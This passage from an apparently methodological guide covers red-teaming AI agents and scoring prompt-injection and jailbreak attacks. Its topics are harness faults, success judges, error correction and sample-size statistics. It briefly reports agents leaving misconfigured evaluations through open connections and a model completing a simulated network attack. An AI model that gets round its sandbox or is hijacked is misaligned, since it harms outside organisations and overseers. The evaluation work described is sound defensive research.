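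The institute then ran attacks for five attacker goals 25 times each. When an attack counted as successful if any attempt worked, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. As in Anthropic's tests, the weaknesses were concentrated, and all 25 attempts failed in about a fifth of the scenarios. The average also combines goals of very different seriousness, from a harmless email to a ransom demand, so CAISI recommends reporting results for each goal separately.

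CAISI has since moved towards attacks that keep changing. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models and succeeded at least once against each. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. A team that wants to reuse one set of attacks across several products should therefore collect attacks that work on the most robust product.

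CAISI describes its current method in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The agent works in a simulated office with synthetic emails, calendars and documents. For each model, CAISI used a development set to choose the most effective of 31 public attacks, then scored that attack on a separate test set so that the selection did not inflate the score. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with open weights. CAISI also ran an automated search for new attacks five times and reported the median and the spread. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models but not for as long as the closed American models.

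The search covered only one attacker goal and one route into the agent, so the ranking could differ for other goals. CAISI keeps the benchmark private, so outsiders can't rerun it.

### Harness faults that produce no error message

A harness can reset every environment correctly and still measure the wrong thing. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) audited an unnamed prompt-injection benchmark and found four faults, none of which stopped a run or triggered a warning.

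**Undelivered attacks.** The harness inserted the attack text only if a description field matched one of four exact phrases. Otherwise it ran the scenario without the attack. The agent never received 39 of the 43 attacks, but the harness counted all 43 as attempts.

**Success by tool name.** The harness recorded a success whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted it to use, even for a legitimate purpose. By that rule, every legitimate refund by the shop's assistant would count as a hijacking. Shaw scored 258 saved runs by this rule and by a stricter one that also required the call to contain the attacker's arguments. The attack success rate was 21.7% under the first rule and 1.2%, or three runs, under the second. Both rates come from the same runs, so the scoring rule explains the whole difference. The runs mix two models and several defences, so 1.2% isn't the rate of any one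 system.

**Failures wrongly attributed to the defence.** All scenarios shared a handful of emails and files, and many ordinary tasks required files that did not exist. The harness counted the resulting failures as requests wrongly blocked by the defence. Agents with no defence also had a high rate of "blocked" requests, which should have revealed the error. When Shaw corrected this kind of error in the saved runs, the rate fell from 10.3% to 6.7%.

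**No traces.** The harness kept only percentages, so nobody could have found the other three faults from its results.

Llama 3.1 8B had an attack success rate of 62.8% with the old harness, but none of the 43 attacks succeeded with Shaw's replacement. The model read the injected text in 41 of them and completed the user's task in 72%, so it wasn't merely failing to act. Another small model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, produced no valid tool calls in ten trivial tasks. Shaw reports its security as unmeasurable, though a harness that didn't check whether the model could call tools would have given it a perfect score.

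The replacement harness checks each scenario before it runs and rejects the whole suite if

- the place for the attack text does not exist;
- the agent has no reason to read that place during the user's task;
- the attacker's goal could never register as a success;
- the environment lacks something the user's task needs.

Shaw validated the harness with these checks, a set of regression tests, the ten trivial tasks and the rescoring of saved runs. This is good evidence that the old scores were wrong, but weaker evidence that the new ones are right. Shaw works alone, has not yet released the full set of attacks, and cites no replication by another team. The harness also repeats the tool-name mistake when scoring the user's task, since it counts the task as done if the agent called the required tools, without checking what the agent did with them.

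Llama's zero successes in 43 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%. The old harness mostly tested one crude piece of default text, while the new one used subtler attacks, so the model may still be vulnerable to the crude one. Shaw also makes this point, and claims only that a valid test does not reproduce the reported vulnerability.

One audit can't show how common these faults are, but Bhagwatkar and colleagues found a similar one in another benchmark, Agent Security Bench. The benchmark added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection and counted any use of them as a successful attack. When the agent could choose its own tools, the attack success rate against GPT-4o fell from 74% to 9%.

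Reading traces is the best protection, but a small sample isn't enough. If a fault affects 0.3% of runs, a tester who reads 50 random traces has an 86% chance of missing it. CAISI suggests using a model to search all the traces. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes such a review of 6,390 transcripts, which found quality problems including refusals and faulty tool use.

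### Simulated and live environments

| | Recorded responses | Simulated environment | Live services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same start each time | Yes | Yes | No |
| Handles unexpected calls | No | Within the simulation | Yes |
| Realism | Low once the agent leaves the recording | Moderate | High |
| Possible harm to outsiders | None if isolated | None if isolated | Real |

Simulations tend to leave out the noise and tool errors of a working system, and often its defenders. In July and August 2026, government testers reported that the open-weight model Kimi K3 had completed an attack on a simulated company network. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the network had a route deliberately built in for the attacker, nobody was there to respond, and the model was not penalized for commands that would have set off alarms. The result shows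 that the model could complete the route, but not how often it would succeed against a defended company.

Live services bring back the variation that the procedure was meant to remove. MCPTox, a benchmark that Baek and colleagues list, uses 45 live tool servers, whose operators can change or close them between runs. Internet access can also change what a test measures. In a set of 40 hacking challenges, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge by finding the answer online. An agent tested next year would find more answers online, which would raise its score without any gain in skill.

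Newer simulations resemble real systems more closely. Ma and colleagues mention one with more than fifty environments that imitate services such as PayPal and Google Workspace. The shop could sensibly run the thousands of attempts needed to measure a success rate in a simulation, then repeat a few successful and a few failed attacks on a staging copy of the real system with test accounts. If the staging copy behaves differently, the simulation is missing something that matters.

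Any of these set-ups can leak if the isolation is faulty. In summer 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents in misconfigured evaluations had reached the systems of real organisations. Girard (2026), in the newsletter post *Agents*, counts five episodes in three weeks in which agents stepped outside their tests, and argues that the press was wrong to call three of them hacks. In one of those three, the agent used a connection that somebody had left open. A small pilot run is unlikely to reveal such a gap. If one attempt in a thousand finds it, 20 pilot attempts will miss it 98% of the time, but agents will go through it about ten times in a full run of 10,000. The tester should test the isolation directly before scaling up, using a harmless script that runs inside the environment and tries to reach an outside server she controls, look up outside addresses and read files left by an earlier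 attempt. All three must fail, and she should run the script again after each change to the configuration.

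## Judging whether an attack succeeded

In a large test, testers have to judge whether each of thousands of attempts succeeded. For the shop's assistant, they can judge most attempts by searching the replies for the staff discount code. But this search misses a reply that spells the code out letter by letter, and it doesn't work when an attack asks for harmful advice instead of a known secret. In those cases, testers use a broader keyword rule, a model or a person to judge the reply.

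### Keyword rules, model judges and people

The usual keyword rule for jailbreaks counts any reply as a success, even gibberish, unless it contains a phrase from a list of refusals, such as "I cannot help with that". Other rules look for signs of compliance, but these can also fail. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a harness that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase from the request.

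Model judges are either safety classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard, which are trained to label text as harmful or harmless, or general chat models given written grading instructions. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found that a classifier caught 97% of successful attacks, but about one in six of its positive verdicts was wrong. Three chat models had similar precision (81 to 94% of their positive verdicts were right) but caught only 6 to 65% of the successful attacks. When Gao put a refusal sentence in front of an otherwise unchanged harmful reply, the chat models reversed their verdicts 39 to 88% of the time.

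A model judge may also refuse to grade harmful text. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) used a judge model without safety training so that refusals to grade would not distort the comparison.

Human graders understand context better than automated ones, but they are slow and need written rules. At Scale AI, a company that sells this kind of testing, graders rate the request before they read the reply. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) explain in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* that the same request looks innocent after a harmless reply and malicious after a dangerous one.

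| Judge | Cost per reply | Consistency | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | Almost nothing | Identical every time | Accepts garbled or irrelevant replies, or refusals that quote the request |
| Safety classifier | Very low | Identical or nearly so at temperature 0 | Misses kinds of harm outside its training categories |
| Chat model with instructions | Often a fraction of a cent | Borderline verdicts can change | Depends on the wording of the instructions, and a refusal sentence can mislead it |
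| Person | Half a minute or more of skilled time | Varies between people | Cannot check claims outside their own knowledge |

The choice of judge can affect verdicts more than the randomness within one judge. In *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, Fujiyama and Shamim (2026) had models judge 34 findings from a security test. Repeatedly querying the same judge changed 1.8% of the verdicts, and using a different panel of three judges changed 4.5%.

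### Disagreement about what counts as success

Judges sometimes disagree without any of them being wrong. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether the model did what the request asked from whether its output could cause harm. In one example, a model asked for fake news wrote an absurd story about pirates, which two judges flagged for violence and two others treated as parody. Of the 76 red-teaming papers Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five had developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

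They also ran eight judges on the same 1,040 replies to Greedy Coordinate Gradient attacks on two Llama models. One of the researchers labelled the replies and counted 48 successes, or 4.6%. The table gives results for four of the judges. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that a judge marks as successes, and specificity is the share of failures that it marks as failures.

| Judge | Successes found (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported ASR |
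|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 85% | 97.3% | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 94% | 98.0% | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 56% | 99.4% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 27% | 95.5% | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation reported the rate closest to 4.6%, but it detected only 13 of the 48 successes. Its false alarms happened to offset most of its misses. A judge can therefore produce a plausible overall rate while missing most of the successful attacks.

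Overall accuracy is just as misleading when successes are rare. A judge that marked every reply as a failure would be right 95% of the time on this data, which is better than OpenAI Moderation's 92%. The best of the eight judges was GPT-4o, given written criteria for harm and asked for a yes-or-no answer.

When a judge gives a score, the attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the cutoff. On a scale from 1 to 5, the same scores gave an ASR of 4.6% when scores of 3 or higher counted as success and 1.3% when only a 5 did.

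One person assigned the labels, so another annotator might have counted more or fewer than 48 successes. Wan and colleagues treat the labels as one explicit reference point, not as the truth. They note that their annotator could tell whether code would work but not whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false.

### Changing the judge in a garak scan

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of changing only the judge in garak, a widely used scanner. They ran 25 attack categories from garak 0.13.2 on three models at temperature 0, with three runs per model, and collected about 23,000 replies. They judged each reply twice, once with garak's own detectors, which are mostly fixed rules, and once with the chat model Grok 4.1.

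The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% in the Continuation category to 97% in the Misleading category. Since both judges read the same replies, the target's randomness cannot explain these disagreements.

To compare the accuracy of garak's detectors and Grok, Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, label the replies in the 22 categories. Garak's detectors matched its labels 72% of the time, and Grok matched them 89% of the time. In the Misleading category, garak's detector matched them only 2% of the time.

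These accuracy figures measure agreement with GPT-5.2. Grok and GPT-5.2 are both chat models and may make the same mistakes, which would make Grok look more accurate than it is. Both also used general instructions for every category, while garak's detectors check for specific outcomes. Some of the detectors' "errors" may therefore come from a different definition of success.

To check GPT-5.2, the first author labelled 200 replies and agreed with it on 93% of them. GPT-5.2 had wrongly counted ten failures as successes and missed four successes. If it was wrong on 7% of all replies, Grok's true accuracy could be between 82% and 96%, and the detectors' between 65% and 79%. These ranges don't overlap, so Grok's overall advantage probably holds, at least under this annotator's definition of success.

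The results for single categories are much less certain because the 200 labels are spread across 25 categories, an average of eight each. GPT-5.2's mistakes also clustered in a few categories, including attacks that use encoded text. On those attacks, Grok's measured accuracy was 74% and the detectors' was 72%, a gap too small to trust. In the Topic category, no judge agreed with GPT-5.2 on more than 63% of replies, which suggests that the definition of success is unclear.

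A tester doesn't have to replace every detector. Using Grok only in the few categories where it helped most raised measured accuracy from 72% to 82% and cost $0.15 per scan. Using it in more categories gave 88.6% for $1.66. Using it everywhere added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $15. This was slightly less accurate than the best mixture because garak's own detectors did better in four categories. A majority vote among three chat models did not beat Grok alone.

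### Repeatable but wrong

Monteuuis and colleagues varied the target's temperature and also studied the randomness of the judge, using two sizes of Llama Guard 3. Their metric counts an attack as successful only if all *k* evaluations return a verdict of "harmful". As *k* rose from one to ten, the success rate fell by 12 to 24 percentage points.

The success rate falls because of how the metric is defined. If a judge marks a borderline reply as harmful 80% of the time, it will do so ten times in a row only 11% of the time. With the judge's temperature at 0, the success rate was the same for ten evaluations as for one, so the whole fall came from the judge. This also suggests that the judge read one saved reply ten times, since ten fresh replies would probably have varied. The metric therefore appears to measure how consistent the judge is, rather than how often the attack would work in ten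 new conversations.

The paper's summary and results contradict each other on the effect of the judge's temperature. According to the summary, raising it from 0 to 1.0 inflates the single-evaluation attack success rate by up to 54 points. In the results, the rate with ten evaluations falls by up to 54 points, from 86% to 32% for the Crescendo attack. One would expect a fall, because a judge that sometimes changes its verdict is less likely to give the same one ten times.

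The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the main text describes an evaluation set of ten prompts but an appendix gives the number as 1,000. With ten prompts, one changed verdict moves the rate by 10 points.

A temperature of 0 is still a sensible setting for a judge, because it makes another team more likely to get the same verdicts from the same saved replies. But getting the same verdict ten times from one judge is no better evidence that the verdict is correct than getting it once. The garak detector that was right 2% of the time, for example, would make the same mistakes in every rerun.

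Agreement between different judges is stronger evidence, but the judges can share a weakness. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of four safety judges with over 6,000 human labels. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time.

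For that result, people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample left out the obvious refusals that any judge would get right. The result shows that judges do badly on difficult cases, but it doesn't measure their accuracy over a whole test or how many successful attacks the first judge missed.

### How repeated attempts multiply false positives

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent Llama 2 7B each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, without any jailbreak, at a temperature of 0.8. A request counted as successful if at least one of its 100 replies was successful.

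| Judge | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3 with grading instructions | 50% |
| Informal manual review | about 42% |

All three automated judges had reported 0% on this model with a single reply per request. If the manual review is roughly right, repeating requests therefore has a real effect, but the keyword rule made that effect look more than twice as large. Some of the replies that Nguyen and colleagues inspected were incoherent text containing words from the request.

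The 42% is only a rough estimate, because the reviewer relied on personal judgment without a written definition of success. The paper also doesn't fully specify which replies each automated judge received, so the selection of replies may explain part of the gap.

Repetition inflates the success rate because the judge can make a mistake on every attempt. If a judge wrongly accepts a failed attempt with probability *f*, and its mistakes are independent, the any-of-*k* formula applies to them too, with *f* in place of *p*. Nguyen and colleagues point out that when *f* is 1%, 50 attempts give at least one false success for 39.5% of requests. When *f* is 5%, 100 attempts do so for 99.4% of requests, so a keyword rule could produce a success rate close to 100% even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Repetition inflates the rate less if the judge's mistakes all come from one kind of reply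 that the model gives to only a few requests.

The same judge can also distort a comparison between attacks. In the study's main test, Nguyen and colleagues included an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It had the highest success rate of the eight attacks under the keyword rule (96.0%) and the lowest under Qwen3 (2.7%). On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 final replies only translated the request back into English.

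When measuring an any-of-*k* rate, a person should check the replies that the judge flagged, at least until they find a real success. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. If 30% of flagged replies are real successes, one flagged reply gives 30% confidence that the attack worked, and five give 83% if the judge's errors are independent.

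### Correcting an observed success rate

If a tester knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, she can estimate the true success rate. Let $\pi$ be the true rate, *r* the rate the judge reports, *Se* its sensitivity and *Sp* its specificity. The judge's positive verdicts consist of the real successes it recognises and the failures it wrongly accepts:

$$r = Se\cdot\pi + (1-Sp)(1-\pi)$$

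Collecting the terms with $\pi$ gives

$$r = (1-Sp) + (Se+Sp-1)\,\pi$$

and therefore

$$\pi = \frac{r+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula this way and credits it to Rogan and Gladen (1978). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the formula for model judges, with both error rates estimated from human-labelled replies.

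Suppose a judge reports a success rate of 20%, and its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9. The corrected rate is

$$\frac{0.2+0.9-1}{0.9+0.9-1}=\frac{0.1}{0.8}=12.5\%$$

If 125 of 1,000 attempts succeed and the judge classifies 90% of both successes and failures correctly, it recognises about 112 of the real successes. It also wrongly accepts about 88 of the 875 failures, so almost half of the 200 reported successes are false.

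At high success rates, the same judge errors make a system look safer than it is. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if its ASR is above 75% in at least one area of misuse. If the judge misses a fifth of real successes and never marks a failure as a success, a jailbreak that works 90% of the time would score 72% and not count as universal.

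### When the correction fails

The formula divides by $Se+Sp-1$, which is zero for a judge that does no better than guessing. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected rate becomes unstable when this number is small. If it is 0.1, a change of one percentage point in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by ten points.

The corrected rate can also be negative. With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.9, an observed rate of 5% becomes −6.25%, because a judge with that specificity should report at least 10% even if no attack works. Either the specificity estimate is wrong or the observed rate is unusually low by chance, and reporting the corrected rate as 0% would hide this. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of film and product recommendations, estimated the specificity for one catalogue from only three labels,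 and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue were negative.

When an attack rarely succeeds, the judge must be extremely specific. If an attack works 0.2% of the time and the judge has 99% specificity, about five in six of its positive verdicts will be false. The tester should then have a person check every positive verdict, or use a direct check such as whether a refund was made.

The most serious problem arises when the judge's error rates differ between the systems being compared. The HarmBench classifier in the study by Wan and colleagues found 17 of the 22 successes on Llama 2 but only 10 of the 26 on Llama 3, mostly because it missed fake news and fake reviews. Applying the average sensitivity of 56% and specificity of 99.4% to both models gives these results:

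| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate reported by the classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| Corrected with average error rates | 6.9% | 2.4% |
| Rate according to the human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |

The correction gives the right average for the two models but widens a gap between them that the human labels don't support. Using separate error rates for each model would have avoided this. A tester also can't use the formula to identify which verdicts are wrong, or apply error rates for single replies directly to an any-of-*k* rate.

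The two error rates are estimates, so the corrected rate is less certain than the observed one. To account for this, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, repeated the correction 10,000 times, each time with resampled data and newly drawn values for sensitivity and specificity. It then reported the range that contained 95% of the results.

### Validating a judge

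A judge's published accuracy on another dataset is weak evidence of how accurately it will judge new attacks, but the tester can measure its accuracy on her own test.

1. Write down what counts as success, with examples of borderline replies, such as the one that only confirms the shop's staff code exists.
2. Fix the judge's model version, instructions, temperature and cutoff.
3. Draw a random sample of replies from the test itself, separately for each type of attack and each target model. Include replies that the judge marked as failures.
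4. Have two people label the sample independently, without seeing the judge's verdict or the name of the model. In the recommender study, the form displayed the verdict, which may have pulled the labels towards it.
5. Record how often the two people disagree, and settle those cases using the written rules. If they disagree often, rewrite the rules and start again.
6. Count the judge's false positives and misses for each attack and model.
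7. Run the judge again on the same replies to measure its consistency, and add a refusal sentence to some of the harmful replies to see whether it changes the verdict.
8. If the results lead to changes in the judge, validate the new version on a fresh sample.

The report should give the judge's error counts, the observed rate and the corrected rate, so that a reader can repeat the calculation. It should also give a separate count of replies that the judge refused to grade.

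When successes are rare, a random sample will contain very few of them, so testers often label equal numbers of positive and negative verdicts. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) did this for two judges of attacks on agents, whose verdicts matched the human check 94% and 98% of the time. All the errors were false positives, so 12% and 4% of the sampled positive verdicts were wrong.

A sample chosen by verdict needs a different formula. If people confirm a share *v* of the positive verdicts and find that a share *m* of the negative verdicts were really successes, the true rate is

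$$\pi = r\,v + (1-r)\,m$$

Suppose the judge marks 20% of 10,000 replies as successes, and people then label 150 of the replies it marked as successes and 150 of those it marked as failures. They confirm 135 of the successes (90%) and find six successes among the marked failures (4%). The corrected rate is $0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.04$, or 21.2%. Calculating sensitivity and specificity from these 300 labels and using the earlier formula would give about 12%, because replies marked as successes make up half of the sample but only 20% of the full test.

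Gao and Schwinn and colleagues suggest correcting the ASR for the judge's precision, and Schwinn and colleagues do this by multiplying the two. In this example that would give 18%, which excludes the false positives but also the successes that the judge missed. The judge wrongly accepted about 200 replies and missed about 320 successes, so checking only its positive verdicts would make the system look safer than it is.

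## How many runs are enough, and when a test fails

Even if the judge never makes a mistake, a measured success rate depends partly on luck, because another set of attempts could give a different count. The number of attempts needed depends on what the tester wants to conclude. Forty attempts can show that an attack works fairly often, but showing that it almost never works takes hundreds or thousands.

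### An interval for one attack

Suppose an attack on the shop's assistant succeeds in 6 of 40 attempts. The measured rate is 15%, but a true success probability of 10% or 25% could plausibly produce the same count. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true probability. If many testers repeated the test, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true probability.

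The textbook 95% interval is the measured rate $\hat p$ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$ for *n* attempts. For 6 successes in 40 attempts, this gives 3.9% to 26.1%. The method works badly in small tests. If no attempt succeeds, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the true rate were certain to be zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true rates. With 100 data points, the textbook interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

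They recommend the Wilson interval instead. It contains every value of *p* for which the measured rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from *p* itself and not from $\hat p$. With $z=1.96$, its two ends are

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 6 in 40, the calculation is

$$\frac{0.150+0.048\pm1.96\sqrt{0.00319+0.00060}}{1.096}=\frac{0.198\pm0.121}{1.096}$$

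which gives 7.1% to 29.1%. Bowyer and colleagues also found that a Bayesian interval works well if it starts from the assumption that all success rates are equally likely. For this example it gives nearly the same range, about 7% to 29%.

| Successes | Measured rate | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 6 of 40 | 15% | 7% to 29% |
| 60 of 400 | 15% | 12% to 19% |
| 600 of 4,000 | 15% | 14% to 16% |

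Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many attempts. The shop's original result, three leaks in ten, shows that the assistant leaks, but ten attempts are too few to estimate precisely how often.

### When no attempt succeeds

An attack that fails 100 times in a row may still work. The largest *p* that *n* clean attempts leave plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which the chance of *n* failures in a row, $(1-p)^n$, is 5%:

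$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 100 attempts, $p_{\max}$ is about 3%. An attacker who also gets 100 attempts would then succeed at least once with a probability of 95%. (The Wilson interval for 0 in 100 ends at 3.7%, because it is two-sided and allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.)

| Success probability to rule out | Clean attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
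| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers assume that no attempt succeeds. A tester who wants to rule out a 1% success rate while tolerating one success needs 473 attempts, and she has to choose that number before she starts.

Which probability to rule out depends on the attacker. Irregular suggests basing cutoffs on what the relevant attackers can afford, with a margin in case their tools are better than the tester's. Suppose the shop wants to be 95% confident that an attacker with *k* attempts has less than a 10% chance of success. The required number of clean attempts is

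$$n=k\,\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9}\approx 28\,k$$

so protection against 100 tries takes about 2,840 clean attempts. A defender who makes only as many attempts as the attacker can never get this assurance.

### More attacks or more repeats

A test of 50 attacks with 20 attempts each has 1,000 verdicts, but they are not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. If an attack has worked nineteen times, the twentieth success tells the tester little about other attacks. The within-attack correlation, written *r*, measures how alike the verdicts on one attack are. It is 0 if every attack has the same success probability, as in system A earlier, and 1 if each attack always works or never does, as in system B. For *n* attacks with *k* attempts each, the effective sample size is

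$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nk}{1+(k-1)r}$$

With 50 attacks, 20 repeats of each and an *r* of 0.5, the 1,000 attempts give as much information as about 95 independent ones. Even unlimited repeats of the same 50 attacks would raise that number only to 100.

Two attempts per attack are enough to estimate *r*. If $\bar p$ is the average success rate and $s$ is the share of attacks that succeed both times, then

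$$r=\frac{s-\bar p^2}{\bar p-\bar p^2}$$

With an average rate of 15% and both attempts succeeding for 8.6% of attacks, *r* is about 0.5.

Even a small *r* matters when each scenario is repeated many times. In Anthropic's computer-use test of Claude Opus 5, all 15 successes in 2,800 attempts came from one of 14 scenarios. This gives an *r* of only about 0.07, but with 200 attempts per scenario, the 2,800 attempts provide about as much information as 200 independent ones. The figure of 200 is rough because the attacker could adapt between attempts. The share of scenarios in which the attacker eventually succeeds has a sample of only 14, and the Wilson interval for 1 in 14 is 1% to 31%.

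*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is its performance on all similar questions. For attacks, benchmark accuracy corresponds to the success rate on the tester's own list, and generalized accuracy corresponds to the success rate on all attacks of the same kind. Which sample size to use depends on which of these rates the tester wants to estimate.

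Suppose the test of 50 attacks gives an average rate of 15%, again with an *r* of 0.5. The margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points for the list and 7.2 points for all similar attacks. A tester who treats the 1,000 verdicts as independent gets 2.2 points, which is too large for the list and too small for all similar attacks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guide, points out that the difference between two models can therefore be significant on a fixed benchmark but not in generalized accuracy.

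Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model for the second quantity. In its simplest form, it assumes that the success probability $p_i$ of attack *i* follows

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}=\mu+u_i$$

where $\mu$ is the model's overall weakness and $u_i$ is the attack's own deviation, drawn from a bell curve. The width of that curve shows how much attacks differ. In tests of 22 models on three question benchmarks, this approach often gave narrower intervals than simple averaging. It also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. On two sets of reasoning tasks, a group of models averaged about 83%, but their answers to each question were more consistent on one set than on the other. Repeating questions is less useful on the more consistent set.

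The extra precision depends on the bell curve fitting the data reasonably well. It fits poorly if most attacks never work and a few always do. The benchmarks in the guide also contained ordinary questions, not attacks.

Related attacks also form clusters. Fifty prompts made from five jailbreak templates may be closer to five independent attacks than to fifty. Bowyer and colleagues simulated this kind of grouping and found that, in small samples, even the usual correction for clusters gave intervals that were too narrow. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size they tried.

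### Splitting a fixed budget

If new attacks cost nothing, the best way to estimate the rate on similar attacks is to try as many different ones as possible, once each. But attacks usually take work to write and check. If a new attack costs *C*, and each attempt costs *c*, the most efficient number of repeats is

$$k=\sqrt{\frac{C}{c}\cdot\frac{1-r}{r}}$$

If each attack costs $5, each attempt costs $0.20 and *r* is 0.5, this gives five repeats per attack. A $600 budget then covers 100 attacks with five attempts each, equivalent to 167 independent attempts. The same budget would cover 115 attacks with one attempt each, equivalent to 115 independent attempts, or 66 attacks with 20 attempts each, equivalent to 126.

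The best split between trying more attacks and repeating each one depends on the question. A developer who wants to know whether a repair stopped one attack should use every run on that attack and its variants. A tester who wants to know how success probabilities vary between attacks needs to run each attack several times.

### Attacks nobody has tried

None of these intervals covers untried attacks. A narrow interval means the tester measured the attacks on her list precisely. The result can extend to similar attacks only if the list resembles a random sample of them, which it rarely does, because testers collect prompts that worked elsewhere or were easy to find. In the US government's hijacking tests, repeating the strongest existing attack more times would have narrowed the interval around its 11% success rate, but it would not have revealed the new attack that succeeded 81% of the time.

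In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) likewise point out that finding a group of inputs on which a system fails proves that it isn't robust, but passing a targeted test doesn't prove that it is. They show that a pass can support a claim of robustness only if the tester's search is guaranteed to find a weak group eventually whenever one exists, and if the budget is large enough. The guarantee applies only to groups above a chosen minimum size, so it may not cover a single rare phrase that gets past the model's safeguards.

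### Comparing two versions

When a developer changes a product, she should run the same attacks on both versions and compare the results attack by attack. Suppose she sends each of 200 attacks once to both versions of the shop's assistant, and the old version fails on 30 and the new one on 18.

| | New version leaks | New version refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version leaks | 14 | 16 |
| Old version refuses | 4 | 166 |

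The 180 attacks with the same result on both versions don't show which is safer. Of the other 20, 16 worked only on the old version and 4 only on the new one. If the change had no effect, each of these 20 would be equally likely to have worked on only the old version or only the new one, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would occur only 1.2% of the time. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. If the developer treated the two runs as unrelated samples, she would get a chance of about 6% and might conclude that she had no clear evidence of an improvement.

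If a tester makes several attempts per attack, she can calculate the difference between the old and new success rates for each attack and average the differences. To find out how often chance alone would produce an average that large, she randomly swaps the labels "old" and "new" within each attack thousands of times. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for estimating an interval for the improvement in small tests, because the other methods they tried gave intervals that were too narrow.

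Detecting small improvements takes many attempts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success rate from 10% to 5%, a tester needs about 435 independent attempts on each version. Pairing usually reduces this number, because some attacks are harder than others on both versions.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, estimates that detecting a drop of 10 percentage points in an agent's performance takes about 100 runs per scenario. This estimate is about right for a drop from 90% to 80% when the old rate is already known. Measuring both versions takes about 220 runs of each. For 50 scenarios at $5 to $15 per run, Bhardwaj estimates that a single check costs $25,000 to $75,000, though the paper's own experiments cost about $0.03 per run.

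### Many categories

If a report compares two versions in 25 attack categories, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, there is a 72% chance that at least one category will appear to have changed when none has.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of categories, so a category counts as changed only if its p-value is at most 0.002. (A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing has changed.) Holm's method gives the same protection but misses fewer real changes. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/25, the next with 0.05/24 and so on, flagging categories until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method allows some false alarms but is designed to keep them to 5% of the flagged categories on average. It finds the largest *i* for which the *i*-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05\,i/25$,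 and flags the categories with the *i* smallest p-values.

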